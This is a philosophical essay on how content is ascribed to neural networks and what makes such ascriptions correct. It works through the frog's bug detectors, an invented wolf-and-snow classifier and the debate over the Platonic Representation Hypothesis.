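# Ascribing Content to Artificial Systems and Explaining What Makes the Ascription Correct

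## The basic terms, and one small network as an example

In the philosophy of mind and language, the content of a thought, a sentence or a picture is what it is about or how it represents things, which determines what would make it accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers developed the notion for people and animals, but people now apply it to machines too. Engineers write that part of an image classifier represents snow, and users say that a chatbot believes Paris is in France or that a chess program wants to win. Each of these remarks assigns a content to a state of an artificial system. A theory of content should explain why people make such remarks and how the remarks help them. It should also identify which remarks are correct and explain what makes them so. Philosophers dispute whether one theory can do both jobs, and whether the second has the kind of answer it seems to call for.

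*Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) begins with John, who judges that the sun is bright. The content of his judgement is that the sun is bright, and the judgement is true if the sun is bright and false if it isn't. John might instead hope that the sun is bright, or somebody might write that it is, in English or in French. The judgement, the hope and the two sentences have the same content but very little else in common.

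In particular, they differ in their vehicle, which is the physical or computational item that carries the content. For the written sentence that is ink on paper, and for John it is presumably some pattern of activity in his brain. In Ryder's example of a thermometer, the vehicle is a column of alcohol 3.5 centimetres high, and the content is that the air temperature is 10°C. People do confuse vehicle and content in machine learning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers for using the word "feature" sometimes for a component inside a network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who reports a new feature may therefore have found either a new vehicle or a new content.

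A content ascription is a statement that some state or system has a certain content, such as "Ann thinks it is Tuesday". If Ann does think so, the ascription is correct, even if today is Wednesday. Ann's mistake is then a case of misrepresentation, because the content of her state does not fit how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a visual example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see some crumpled paper blowing along and take it for a cat. The paper is the target of your visual state, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion. The state's content is *cat*, and the error is the mismatch between target and content. Many philosophers think that a state that could never misrepresent would not represent anything either. If whatever sets off the cat-state counted as part of its content, the state would mean "cat or crumpled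 paper", and having it in response to the paper would not be an error.

The last everyday term is propositional attitude, which means a state such as belief, desire or intention that is directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the proposition that it is hot outside. One person believes it, another wants it to be true, and a third gives it a probability of one half. The person who believes it leaves their coat at home, but the person who only wants it to be hot may still need one. So it is seldom enough to know which proposition a system represents. Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. He allows that a thermostat may not have propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, but thinks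 it plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.

Two questions are easily confused: what content a state has, and what makes that its content. John can easily say what he judges, which is that the sun is bright. He has no idea which facts about his brain, his past or his surroundings make this a judgement about the sun, and there is no reason he should. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to water, which everyone can recognise but which took chemistry to explain. A metaphysics of content is an account of the facts that give a state its content. For words and sentences, such an account is usually called metasemantics.

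For the thermometer, it may be enough to say that people read it that way. Ryder notes that giving the same answer for John threatens a regress, because the readers' own thoughts also have contents that need explaining. With a component inside a neural network, even identifying the content is hard, because nobody can ask it what it means and usually no designer gave it a meaning. Any theory of its content has to broadly respect the ascriptions people already make with confidence in other cases.

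### The frog

Philosophers faced this problem with animals well before networks, and their standard example is the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres responded when a small dark object moved into view, and kept responding if it stopped there. These fibres did not respond to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large object. They also did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced an excellent response, but fixing the object to the photograph and moving the two together produced none.

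They said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The frog's behaviour partly fits the name. A frog will starve among food that does not move, but it will leap at a dangled scrap of meat, or at nearly anything else of the right size that moves like an insect.

"Bug perceiver" is already a loose content ascription. The candidates that philosophers usually discuss are *fly*, *frog food* and *small, dark, moving thing* (the last is shorthand, since the fibres' response also depends on edges and contrast). Around a pond where the small, dark, moving things are mostly flies, and flies are food, the choice hardly matters. It starts to matter when something else passes, such as the stray BB pellet that Bergman mentions. The pellet may well trigger the frog's inner state, although few would say that the state is about pellets. If the state means *fly*, the pellet causes a misrepresentation,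 and so would an edible beetle. If it means *frog food*, the pellet causes a misrepresentation but the beetle does not. If it means *small, dark, moving thing*, the frog represents the pellet accurately, even though it then swallows something useless as food.

The three readings are rivals, rather than more and less detailed descriptions of the same state, because they differ on which of the frog's responses are mistakes. The recordings can't settle which reading is correct, because supporters of all three can accept the same data. We also can't reject *small, dark, moving thing* by arguing that it makes the frog infallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even one of its own limbs, and those would be errors on all three readings.

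One could also say that the facts single out none of the candidates, which is called indeterminacy. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same dispute over TSDNs, another type of neuron, where the candidates are *prey*, *flying insect*, *small target* and *black dot*. It observes that we may disagree about which is right, but we are reluctant to concede that the content is indeterminate. That reluctance is a weak argument by itself, but there is a better one behind it. If this neuron has no determinate content, then many states inside human brains probably have none either, and cognitive science relies on ascribing contents to those states.

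### As much machine learning as the question needs

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. In the description by Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that input, and it goes on to the next layer. In an image classifier the first layer receives the pixels and the last one produces a score for each possible label. Activations change with every photograph, while the weights stay put once training is over. (Chalmers suggests that this is also where to look for different sorts of attitude. Something like a passing judgement would be in the activations, and something like a standing belief, the kind people keep while asleep, would be in the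 weights.)

An algorithm sets the network's weights. Engineers first choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing at its task. For a classifier, the loss is high when the scores are far from the labels people attached to the photographs. The algorithm then adjusts the weights a little at a time, example after example, to reduce the loss. This loss depends only on the network's final output, so it doesn't specify what any unit in the middle should stand for.

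Researchers use two basic tools to study what happens between a network's input and its output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, though the rest of the network may not use it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, such as setting a unit to zero, made to see what changes downstream. It can show that a unit affects the output.

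### An invented network: wolves, dogs and snow

The frog is a complicated animal with a long evolutionary history, so this section uses a simpler, invented example in which every relevant number is known. A network sorts photographs into wolves and dogs, and its training set contains equal numbers of each. In the training photographs, 90% of the wolves and 10% of the dogs stand on snow. One internal unit is active exactly when there is snow in the picture. Its activity counts as evidence for "wolf" in the final layer only in the sense that the connection has a positive weight, so the "wolf" score rises when the unit is active.

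*Why Should I Trust You? (2016)* describes a real classifier very like the invented network. It was deliberately trained badly, to test whether people would notice, on 20 photographs picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue after seeing a set of the classifier's answers, and 25 did after also seeing which parts of each image led to the answer. The invented network has a weaker correlation (90% and 10% instead of all and none) and only a single unit to argue about.

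Suppose the training set has 1,000 correctly labeled photographs: 450 of wolves on snow, 50 of wolves elsewhere, 50 of dogs on snow, and 450 of dogs elsewhere. The unit is active for 500 of the photographs, and 450 of those show a wolf.

There are three candidates for what the unit represents when it is active. The first is *snow*, which is always present when the unit is active. The second is *wolf*, because the final layer uses the unit's activity to decide whether the photograph shows a wolf, and the network is for telling wolves from dogs. The third is *would be labelled "wolf"*, meaning that the people who prepared the training set would give the photograph that label. The loss compared the output only with the labels, which is a reason to consider this candidate even though it sounds contrived. It differs from *wolf* whenever those people would mistake a dog for a wolf. The verdicts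 on an active unit are as follows.

| Photograph | If the unit means *snow* | If it means *wolf* | If it means *would be labelled "wolf"* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow, which labellers would call a wolf | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Dog on snow, which labellers would call a dog | accurate | in error | in error |
| Dog on snow, which labellers would mistake for a wolf | accurate | in error | accurate |

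(The table takes an inactive unit to make no claim either way. If inactivity meant "no wolf", the 50 wolves that stand elsewhere would count as errors too.)

Suppose the network is given a photograph of an ordinary dog on snow and answers "wolf" because of the snow. All sides can agree that the answer is wrong, but they disagree about where the error occurred. If the unit means *wolf*, it misrepresented the animal, and the final layer's inference from that representation was reasonable. If the unit means *snow*, it was accurate, and the error lies in the later inference from snow to wolf. That inference was fairly reliable in training, where it was right for 450 of 500 snowy photographs, but it would be very unreliable for pictures of a sled race, where the animals on the snow are dogs.

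A probe that reads only this unit classifies photographs as snow or no snow without error, and as wolf or dog correctly in 900 cases out of 1,000. The perfect score for snow does not by itself settle whether the unit means *snow*. If a state could mean only what it accompanies without exception, misrepresentation would be impossible, for the same reason as in the example of the cat and the crumpled paper.

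Intervening on the unit does not obviously settle whether it represents *wolf* or *snow* either. Forcing it to zero on the photograph of the dog lowers the "wolf" score, perhaps enough to change the answer to "dog". This corrects a false representation if the unit represents *wolf*, but if it represents *snow*, the intervention deletes an accurate representation and the answer happens to improve. Millière and Buckner describe this kind of intervention as a way to check whether a network's mistake comes from misrepresentation, but only once a theory has supplied a candidate content and a standard of correctness for it.

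## Two standards for judging a theory of content

We need a theory of content to decide whether the content of the invented network's unit is *snow* or *wolf*, and we need some idea of what a good theory would achieve in order to choose one. Stich (1992), in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, complained that philosophers argued constantly about causal, teleological and functional role theories, and various mixtures of these, but said very little about which question the theories should answer or what would count as answering it correctly.

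### Describing the concept, or saying what representation is

Stich thinks several projects go under the same name, and he sorts them into two families. Projects in one family describe a concept. People easily say things like "my wife hopes that I won't be late for dinner," and they mostly agree about when such remarks are appropriate. Stich infers that they share largely unspoken knowledge of when to make them. A theory of content could aim to write that knowledge down, much as linguists write down rules of grammar that speakers follow but can't state. The theory would be right if it described the knowledge accurately.

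He compares this to research on folk physics, the assumptions people rely on about moving objects. Psychologists found that many people's assumptions are closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's physics. So a psychologist can describe folk physics perfectly even though folk physics is false. Similarly, people might ascribe beliefs to each other smoothly and usefully for their whole lives while relying on a mistaken psychology.

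The other family of projects is about representation itself. Stich compares these projects to the study of disease. Anthropologists have studied how different cultures conceive of disease, but learning what disease is requires studying biology or medicine. Similarly, a project of this kind can ignore what ordinary people think about representation. It starts from the notion that the best cognitive science uses and clarifies it where it is vague.

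That last step makes the project less like medicine than the comparison suggests, because doctors study sick people, whereas Stich's theorist begins by studying how scientists use a word. Both families therefore start from somebody's practice of ascribing content, but they differ over whose practice it is and what they do with it afterwards. Roughly, describing a concept is judged by the explanatory standard, and saying what representation is is judged by the correctness standard. The match is only rough because the explanatory standard also requires an account of why ascriptions are useful, and someone could describe the concept completely without giving one.

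### Definitions and counterexamples

In Stich's view, most philosophers were using a method that could not work for either project. A typical article offered a definition of the form "mental state M has the content p if and only if ...", and a typical reply described a case, often an imaginary one, where the definition seemed to give the wrong result. Philosophers have argued this way since Socrates. The method makes sense only if the concept being defined has necessary and sufficient conditions, and if people already know enough about the concept to judge cases they have never imagined.

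The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had gathered evidence against the assumption that concepts have necessary and sufficient conditions. On Rosch's early proposal, people decide whether something is a bird by comparing it to a prototype that flies, sings and has feathers. Emus neither fly nor sing, but people still classify them as birds. Later psychologists suggested that people compare new items to remembered examples, use something like a small scientific theory, or put a concept together on the spot. Stich admitted that nobody had systematically studied concepts like *believing that p*. He argued by induction that since no everyday concept psychologists had studied turned out to have a strict definition, the concept of content probably doesn't have one either.

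If he is right, philosophers who want to describe the concept should use the methods of psychologists and linguists instead. The argument has less force against a definition of representation itself. A biologist could define birds by their ancestry, and the definition could be correct even if nobody's prototype of a bird includes ancestry. In the same way, there could be a strict condition for having the content *snow* that nobody has in mind. But anyone who says this can no longer treat intuitions about imaginary cases as decisive, because those intuitions come from the prototypes, or whatever else people use.

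### Cummins's method, and pluralism

Stich knew of only one author who had explicitly taken up the project of saying what representation is, Robert Cummins in a 1989 book. Cummins first finds out what representation is supposed to explain in a particular science, and then works out what representation would have to be in order to explain it.

Cummins applied the method to computational theories of cognition, which treat a mind as a formal system whose symbols have an interpretation. According to Stich, what a system represents in the resulting sense does not depend on its history or surroundings, so two physically identical systems represent the same things. Cummins thought that what somebody believes, in the everyday sense, depends partly on their environment, and he concluded that computational theories are not about beliefs and desires. So the method can produce a notion of representation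 that differs from the everyday one.

It can also give different answers in different sciences. Cummins thought it naive to expect neuroscience, connectionism and the older computational theories to share one notion of representation, and Stich agrees. On Stich's pluralist view, each notion has its own correct theory, and these theories don't compete. He doesn't expect one branch of cognitive science and its notion of representation to displace the others, because there are many phenomena to explain and many levels at which to explain them.

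This seems plausible, but it doesn't resolve the disputes in the examples. *Snow* and *wolf* are rival answers about what one unit represents, and people working in the same laboratory on the same explanation can disagree about which is right. Pluralism about notions of representation leaves open whether there is a right answer once somebody has picked a notion.

### Nine conditions from two lists

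In 2007, William Ramsey proposed at least five conditions that a theory should meet. Egan uses them to assess her own view in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, then lists four more that she describes as widely accepted for an account of content in cognitive neuroscience. Ramsey's conditions mostly concern what makes something a representation at all, and Egan's concern which content it has. Neither philosopher sorts the conditions under an explanatory and a correctness standard, but one can do so as follows.

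| Condition | List | Main standard it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mental representations work enough like clear cases such as public language and maps | Ramsey | Explanatory: the theory stays on the thing that people ascribe |
| Content is causally relevant to what a representation does in cognition | Ramsey | Explanatory: it accounts for why mentioning content helps to explain behaviour |
| Things that clearly don't represent don't count as representations | Ramsey | Correctness: some ascriptions have to come out false |
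| The account doesn't presuppose abilities such as understanding | Ramsey | Correctness: one unexplained content can't be what makes another ascription correct |
| The account doesn't explain representation away, for example by reducing it to a mere causal relay | Ramsey | Explanatory: there has to be some point left in talking about content |
| States have determinate contents | Egan | Correctness |
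| States can misrepresent | Egan | Correctness |
| The account is naturalistic, so it specifies what gives a state its content without using notions like meaning | Egan | Correctness: it concerns what makes an ascription correct |
| The account fits how cognitive neuroscientists actually ascribe content | Egan | Explanatory |

Some rows could fit under either standard. For example, one condition requires a theory to reject ascriptions to things that clearly don't represent, but we know which things those are only because people already agree about them. Egan points out that determinacy and misrepresentation belong together, because the frog's state can be right or wrong about a pellet only if something settles what the state means.

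The naturalistic condition is the most disputed. Stich thinks the demand is misguided. He points out that nobody can define the phoneme /p/ or grooming among primates in purely physical or biological terms, yet it would be perverse to conclude that primates don't groom. Trained observers agree closely on when primates are grooming, and Stich thinks this is enough to make the notion of grooming scientifically respectable.

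Agreement may be enough for respectability, but it doesn't establish correctness, since people who share a mistaken folk physics will also agree about where a ball is going to land. The grooming example does show that we can keep the correctness standard without the naturalistic condition. A theory could identify the correct ascriptions and explain what makes them correct without a definition in the vocabulary of physics.

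### Why a theory should meet both standards

Suppose a team of engineers inspects the invented network and names the snow unit "the wolf detector". A theory that only describes practice could explain why they chose that name. Most of the training photographs that activated the unit showed wolves, and the engineers wanted a short name that would help them follow what the network was doing. But we couldn't use the theory to judge whether the name is right, because it would have explained "snow detector", or any other name, in the same way.

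One could object that practice includes correction. The engineers might drop the name after seeing the unit respond to an empty snowfield, and a good description of their practice would include this and perhaps even predict it. But not every change of mind is an improvement. They might equally have started with "snow detector" and given it up because their manager preferred wolves. To distinguish the two cases, a theory has to identify what good corrections respond to, and then it does more than describe. (Someone could hold that a correct ascription simply is one that ideal ascribers would settle on. That is an answer to the correctness standard too, and a close relative of interpretationism.)

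A theory can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a theory says that every unit in a neural network represents the temperature of the chip it runs on, and that the temperature represented, in degrees Celsius, is the unit's activation multiplied by 100. A unit with an activation of 0.4 represents the chip as being at 40 degrees, and misrepresents it if the chip is at 55 degrees. This theory assigns determinate contents, allows for error and uses only physical and mathematical terms, so it meets three of Egan's four conditions. It also determines whether any given ascription is correct. Yet nobody would accept it as a discovery about representation. It conflicts with every ascription that people make with confidence and doesn't explain why they make them, so it is a theory of something other than representation.

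In discussing eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs or desires, Stich considers how far a theory can depart from practice before it changes the subject. If a word refers only to whatever fits the common description of it, every correction changes the subject. Stich notes that hardly anything we now believe in would then exist, since scientists will probably improve all of our current theories. William Lycan held a much more relaxed view, on which "belief" points dimly towards some natural kind, so we could be wrong about a great deal and still be talking about belief. Stich thinks this is too relaxed, because it would let us say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen.

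He considered looking for something in between, then decided that there was probably no single correct account of reference. That would leave many intermediate cases open, perhaps including the notion of representation that Cummins found in computational theories. The argument here depends only on the extreme case, the chip theory, which fits no common description of representation. It also isn't a better account of something people had already been trying to describe, since nobody has ever called a unit a snow detector because of a chip's temperature.

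### Is the procedure circular?

A theory of content has to start from the practice of ascribing content and also be able to correct it. Its main data are ascriptions that have worked well. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea (2013), who is a pluralist about the metaphysics of content, recommends asking what determines content in a variety of information-processing models that have made successful predictions in psychology and neuroscience. But building the theory from ascriptions and then using it to judge ascriptions seems circular.

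The circle would be vicious if the theory and the ascriptions had no support except each other. The history of the word "gold" shows how to avoid this. People collected gold by its look and weight long before anyone knew what it was. Chemists could then study the pieces, find out what most of them had in common, and throw out the fool's gold that had been collected with the rest. They could do this because their tests didn't depend on what anybody called a piece.

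Ascriptions of content have something similar but weaker, since people use them to make predictions that can fail. An engineer who thinks the unit represents snow expects it to be active for a photograph of a sled race, while one who thinks it represents wolves expects it to be inactive, because there are no wolves in the picture. Anyone can check by running the photograph through the network, without having a theory of content.

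However, the engineer who favours *wolf* can add that the unit often misrepresents dogs on snow as wolves, and then the two engineers expect the same activations. Tests of this kind can rule out a bad ascription, such as *cat*, without singling out one of the remaining candidates. The procedure is therefore ordinary mutual adjustment between theory and data, not a vicious circle, but it is not guaranteed to produce a unique answer.

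Williams and colleagues recount a real example from research on whether language models have beliefs. In 2023, two groups reported that they could use probes to decode from a model's activations whether a statement given to the model was true. One of them, Azaria and Mitchell, described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly. They also argued that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system uses it in a way that causes behaviour appropriate to what is believed. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the generalisation problem, and intervened on the activations to see whether the outputs changed in the right way.

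Philosophers had long held that a person's beliefs must guide behaviour. They used this requirement to challenge the ascription of beliefs to language models, which led to experiments that could have produced results against the researchers' own claims. Work on language models also led to changes in the standard for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for a belief in a language model and allowed that a state could meet them to a greater or lesser degree, which makes belief less of a yes-or-no matter than it is in most everyday talk.

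### Philosophers who separate the standards

Stich would not ask one theory to meet both standards, because he regards description and the study of representation itself as different projects. He is right that someone can pursue the descriptive project alone. But the study of representation itself can't be wholly independent of practice, because on his own account it starts with a description of what scientists do. Cummins's method also depends on practice, since he sets everyday ascriptions aside but still has to explain the ascriptions made within a science.

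Egan gives practice more weight than many of the philosophers she criticises do. She observes that computational theorists go on ascribing content although philosophers have found no widely accepted naturalistic basis for it, and she doubts that the theorists have discovered one themselves. This is weaker evidence than it may look, since people also handled gold competently before there was any chemistry. Another of her arguments seems stronger. Philosophers could keep adding clauses to their favourite content-fixing relation until it gave the right verdicts, but if it became too elaborate, we would be left wondering why that relation should determine content. A theory could therefore ascribe the correct content in every case without explaining why it is correct.

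In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan offers her own solution, which does without any special relation between a state and what it is about and treats the ascription of content as always pragmatic. This solution keeps the explanatory standard and makes correctness depend partly on what the person giving the explanation wants to explain.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

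The difference between the standards matters for a much-discussed claim in machine learning. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. The training data are like the shadows on the wall, and the networks supposedly recover more and more of the world outside.

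Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function *f* that assigns a list of numbers to each input. This is the ordinary engineering sense of the word, which doesn't require the numbers to be about anything. The similarity between two inputs *a* and *b* is the inner product of their lists, ⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Together, these similarities make up the network's kernel. Two networks are aligned to the extent that their kernels agree, so the method compares how similar the inputs are to each other in each network and ignores the individual numbers.

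To compare networks that handle different kinds of data, the study used images from Wikipedia with their captions. Each item *i* is an image and its caption. *V*(*i*) is the set of ten other items whose images a vision model places closest to the image, and *L*(*i*) is the set of ten other items whose captions a language model places closest to the caption. If the two sets share three items, the score for item *i* is 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all items, which is the average of |*V*(*i*) ∩ *L*(*i*)| / *k*, where *k* is the number of neighbours in each set.

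Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks were also more alike. But the highest alignment score between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

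### What survives the 2026 reanalysis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity overstate how similar larger networks are, for two reasons. First, a wider network assigns a longer list of numbers to each input, and when the lists are long relative to the number of inputs, even unrelated networks get a positive score on measures that compare all similarities at once. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

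They corrected for both by randomly reassigning the captions to the images many times, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. After each shuffle they searched for the best pair of layers, and they set a threshold that only 5% of these chance scores exceed. A score at or below the threshold becomes zero, and a higher score becomes (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold). For example, 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes about 0.17.

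Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this removed most of the evidence for convergence on the global measures. The correlation between a language model's capability and its score on one such measure, linear centred kernel alignment, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Huh and colleagues had used shared neighbours as their main measure, so their central result largely survives. Gröger and colleagues say they are refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it. They propose that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

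Even this may be too narrow. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the measures being compared differed in more than whether they were local or global. The local measure used only which items were neighbours, while the global measures also depended on numerical similarities. So they built a global measure that doesn't compare the distances themselves. For each network they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items, and counted how many links two networks had in common. Larger models generally agreed more on this measure too, and the results closely tracked those for shared neighbours.

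When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, agreement fell sharply at both scales. In one setting, where a 1% difference in distance reduces the credit for a shared link to about 37%, less than 6% of the original agreement remained. A stricter test inevitably lowers agreement somewhat, but the advantage of larger models faded too. Their measure captures only one kind of global structure, so it is too early to say that global structure converges in general.

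### Alignment and content

These papers disagree about which similarities different networks share. As Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, none of the measurements settles what the networks represent. They don't object to the engineering sense of "representation", and they accept that the hypothesis has a modest reading, on which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to inferring from alignment that models are recovering the structure of reality. That inference requires knowing what fixes the content of the models' states, and alignment doesn't solve what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state means *cat* and not *cat or crumpled paper*.

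Suppose we train a second network on the same photographs as the wolf network, and it also develops a unit that is active exactly when there is snow. Compared only with each other, the two units align perfectly. But both could represent snow, wolves, or what people would label "wolf", and the second network gives us no new reason to prefer any of these.

The mathematical argument in the original paper has the same limitation. Huh and colleagues imagine a world of separate events in which every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption. They show that certain networks, trained to tell which observations occur close together, would end up with the kernel

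⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + constant,

where *P*(*a* | *b*) is the probability of *a* given that *b* occurs nearby. Because images, captions and events correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for all three. A vision network and a language network would therefore arrive at the same kernel, which also captures how the events themselves go together.

Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues say that the proof strictly holds only for the idealised case. Even if it held everywhere, the kernel would fit the events, the images and the captions equally well, so perfect convergence wouldn't settle which of them the network represents. Huh and colleagues also allow that an "event" could be just an index for observations, with no further physical meaning. There is also no consensus about what the models converge on in a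 more technical sense, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.

Landau and Keren also cite the reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but it gives them less support than they suggest. Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity between two models, and the disjunction problem would remain even if every calibrated similarity score were 1.

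A more serious reply would come from philosophers who think that content depends on structural similarity, like that between a map and the land it depicts. For them, the structure that networks share could partly fix content. They would still have to say which of the many things with that structure the network represents, which is the difficulty Egan raises for such theories. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a little evidence for their view. Among small networks that recognise handwritten digits, those whose output neurons had more similar weights across training runs were also easier to decode, and the paper suggests that convergence may reduce ambiguity. But a decoder can only be scored against a right answer, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the neurons represent.

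Landau and Keren recommend identifying the vehicles inside a network, finding out how they contribute to its successes and failures, and tracing how later parts of the network use them. This would clearly improve on measuring alignment alone. But we already have all of this information about the wolf network, and to decide whether the unit represents snow or wolves, we also need a theory of which of these facts fix its content.

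## Realism: natural facts settle which ascription is correct

Realists about content think that some facts about the wolf network make one ascription correct and the others mistaken, whatever anyone believes or wants. On this view, the unit would still represent snow, or wolves, or whatever it represents, even if nobody had ever looked inside the network. Most realists also want these to be natural facts, such as causes, correlations and histories of selection, so that they don't explain one content in terms of another.

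### Why realists think content is real

The main argument for realism is that content ascriptions explain why things go well or badly, and it is hard to see how they could if they described nothing real. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) gives the example of a man who misses his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. His error explains why he misses it and by how much. If he is wrong by fifteen minutes, he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train has left. Accurate representation explains success in the same way. A rat finds its way to food because cells in its hippocampus correctly represent where it is, and when they misrepresent its location, it sets off in the wrong direction.

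However, whether the cells are right depends on where the rat is, and whether they are right seems to make no difference to how they affect one another. A physiologist could in principle describe how the maze stimulates the rat's senses, how the signals produce movements, and how the movements change the rat's position, without mentioning content. Shea compares this case with Moniac, a machine that models the British economy with water in tanks. The water levels stand for national income, imports and tax, but the water flows as it does only because of its physical properties.

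Shea replies that content instead explains how the animal succeeds in its surroundings. The rat reaches the food from different starting points and with different movements, but on each successful trip the cells matched its location. Some mechanisms, such as a rifle, have no pattern like this. The trigger moves the firing pin, the pin ignites the primer, and the bullet leaves the barrel. We could say that the pin represents that somebody has pulled the trigger, but we would only be repeating the causal story. Shea therefore rejects this ascription. He also rejects ascribing content to certain bacteria that contain a small magnet and swim in whichever direction it turns them.

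This is a good argument that successful ascriptions describe some real relation between a state and the world, but a weaker argument that each state has only one such relation. The wolf network's unit, for example, has one real connection to snow and another to wolves.

### Shea's task functions

Success requires a standard. When a river sweeps a spider away, the spider isn't succeeding or failing at being swept away. Shea bases his standard on what he calls task functions. Roughly, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of circumstances, and if some process has stabilised the behaviour because it led to that outcome. The process can be natural selection or learning from feedback, or the behaviour can persist because the outcome helps the organism stay alive. Reaching food probably qualifies in all three ways for the rat.

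A system performs such a task using internal states that are usefully related to things outside it. The relation may be a correlation, as when a cell fires mostly when an edge is present. It may also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented, as in the rat's internal map of its surroundings. On Shea's account, a state's content comes from whichever relation directly explains how the system performs the task. His pluralism therefore covers both the stabilising process and the relation, since each can vary from case to case.

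Shea leaves aside conscious states and ordinary beliefs and desires, and concentrates on the simpler states that psychologists and neuroscientists describe. That makes his account a natural one to try on a unit in a network, and he counts computers among the systems it could cover. He chose his definitions so that content would be useful in explanations, but the account is still realist. Whether a particular state meets the definitions depends on its relations and history, and it would meet them even if nobody were around to explain anything.

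### Information and use

Realists disagree most about how much a state's content depends on what the state correlates with (an information principle) and how much it depends on what the state causes in the rest of the system and in the system's behaviour (a use principle). The wolf network is a useful test because its unit correlates best with snow but drives the "wolf" score.

We can put numbers on the correlations with mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing, on average, by observing another. For the unit's state *U* and a feature *X* of the photograph, it is

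*I*(*U*; *X*) = Σ *p*(*u*, *x*) log₂ [ *p*(*u*, *x*) / ( *p*(*u*) *p*(*x*) ) ].

Here *p*(*u*, *x*) is how often the unit is in state *u* while the feature has the value *x*, and *p*(*u*) *p*(*x*) is how often this would happen if the two were unrelated. The sum covers the four combinations of the unit being active or inactive and the feature being present or absent. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

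In the training set, half of the photographs have snow and an active unit, and the other half have neither. The other two combinations never occur and add nothing to the sum, so

*I*(unit; snow) = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit.

For wolves, an active unit goes with a wolf in 45% of the photographs and with a dog in 5%, and an inactive unit goes with a dog in 45% and with a wolf in 5%. So

*I*(unit; wolf) = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

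Since all 1,000 labels are correct, the unit also carries about 0.53 bits about the label.

A state's meaning can't in general be whatever it shares the most information with, although that rule would make the unit mean *snow*. Shea points out that a brain state usually correlates most strongly with its immediate neighbours, such as the signal that triggered it. In the network, the unit shares one full bit with the pattern of pixels that activates it, and one full bit with the change it makes to the "wolf" score. Animals also rely on weak correlations when the stakes are high. For example, it may be worth running from a sound that only slightly raises the chance of a predator.

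### Dretske and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske developed the best-known information theory of content in 1981. In its strict form, a state carries the information that P only if the probability of P given the state is 1. In the training set, when the unit is active, the probability of snow is 1, while the probability of a wolf and the probability of the label "wolf" are both 0.9. Dretske's condition therefore allows *snow* and rules out the other two candidates.

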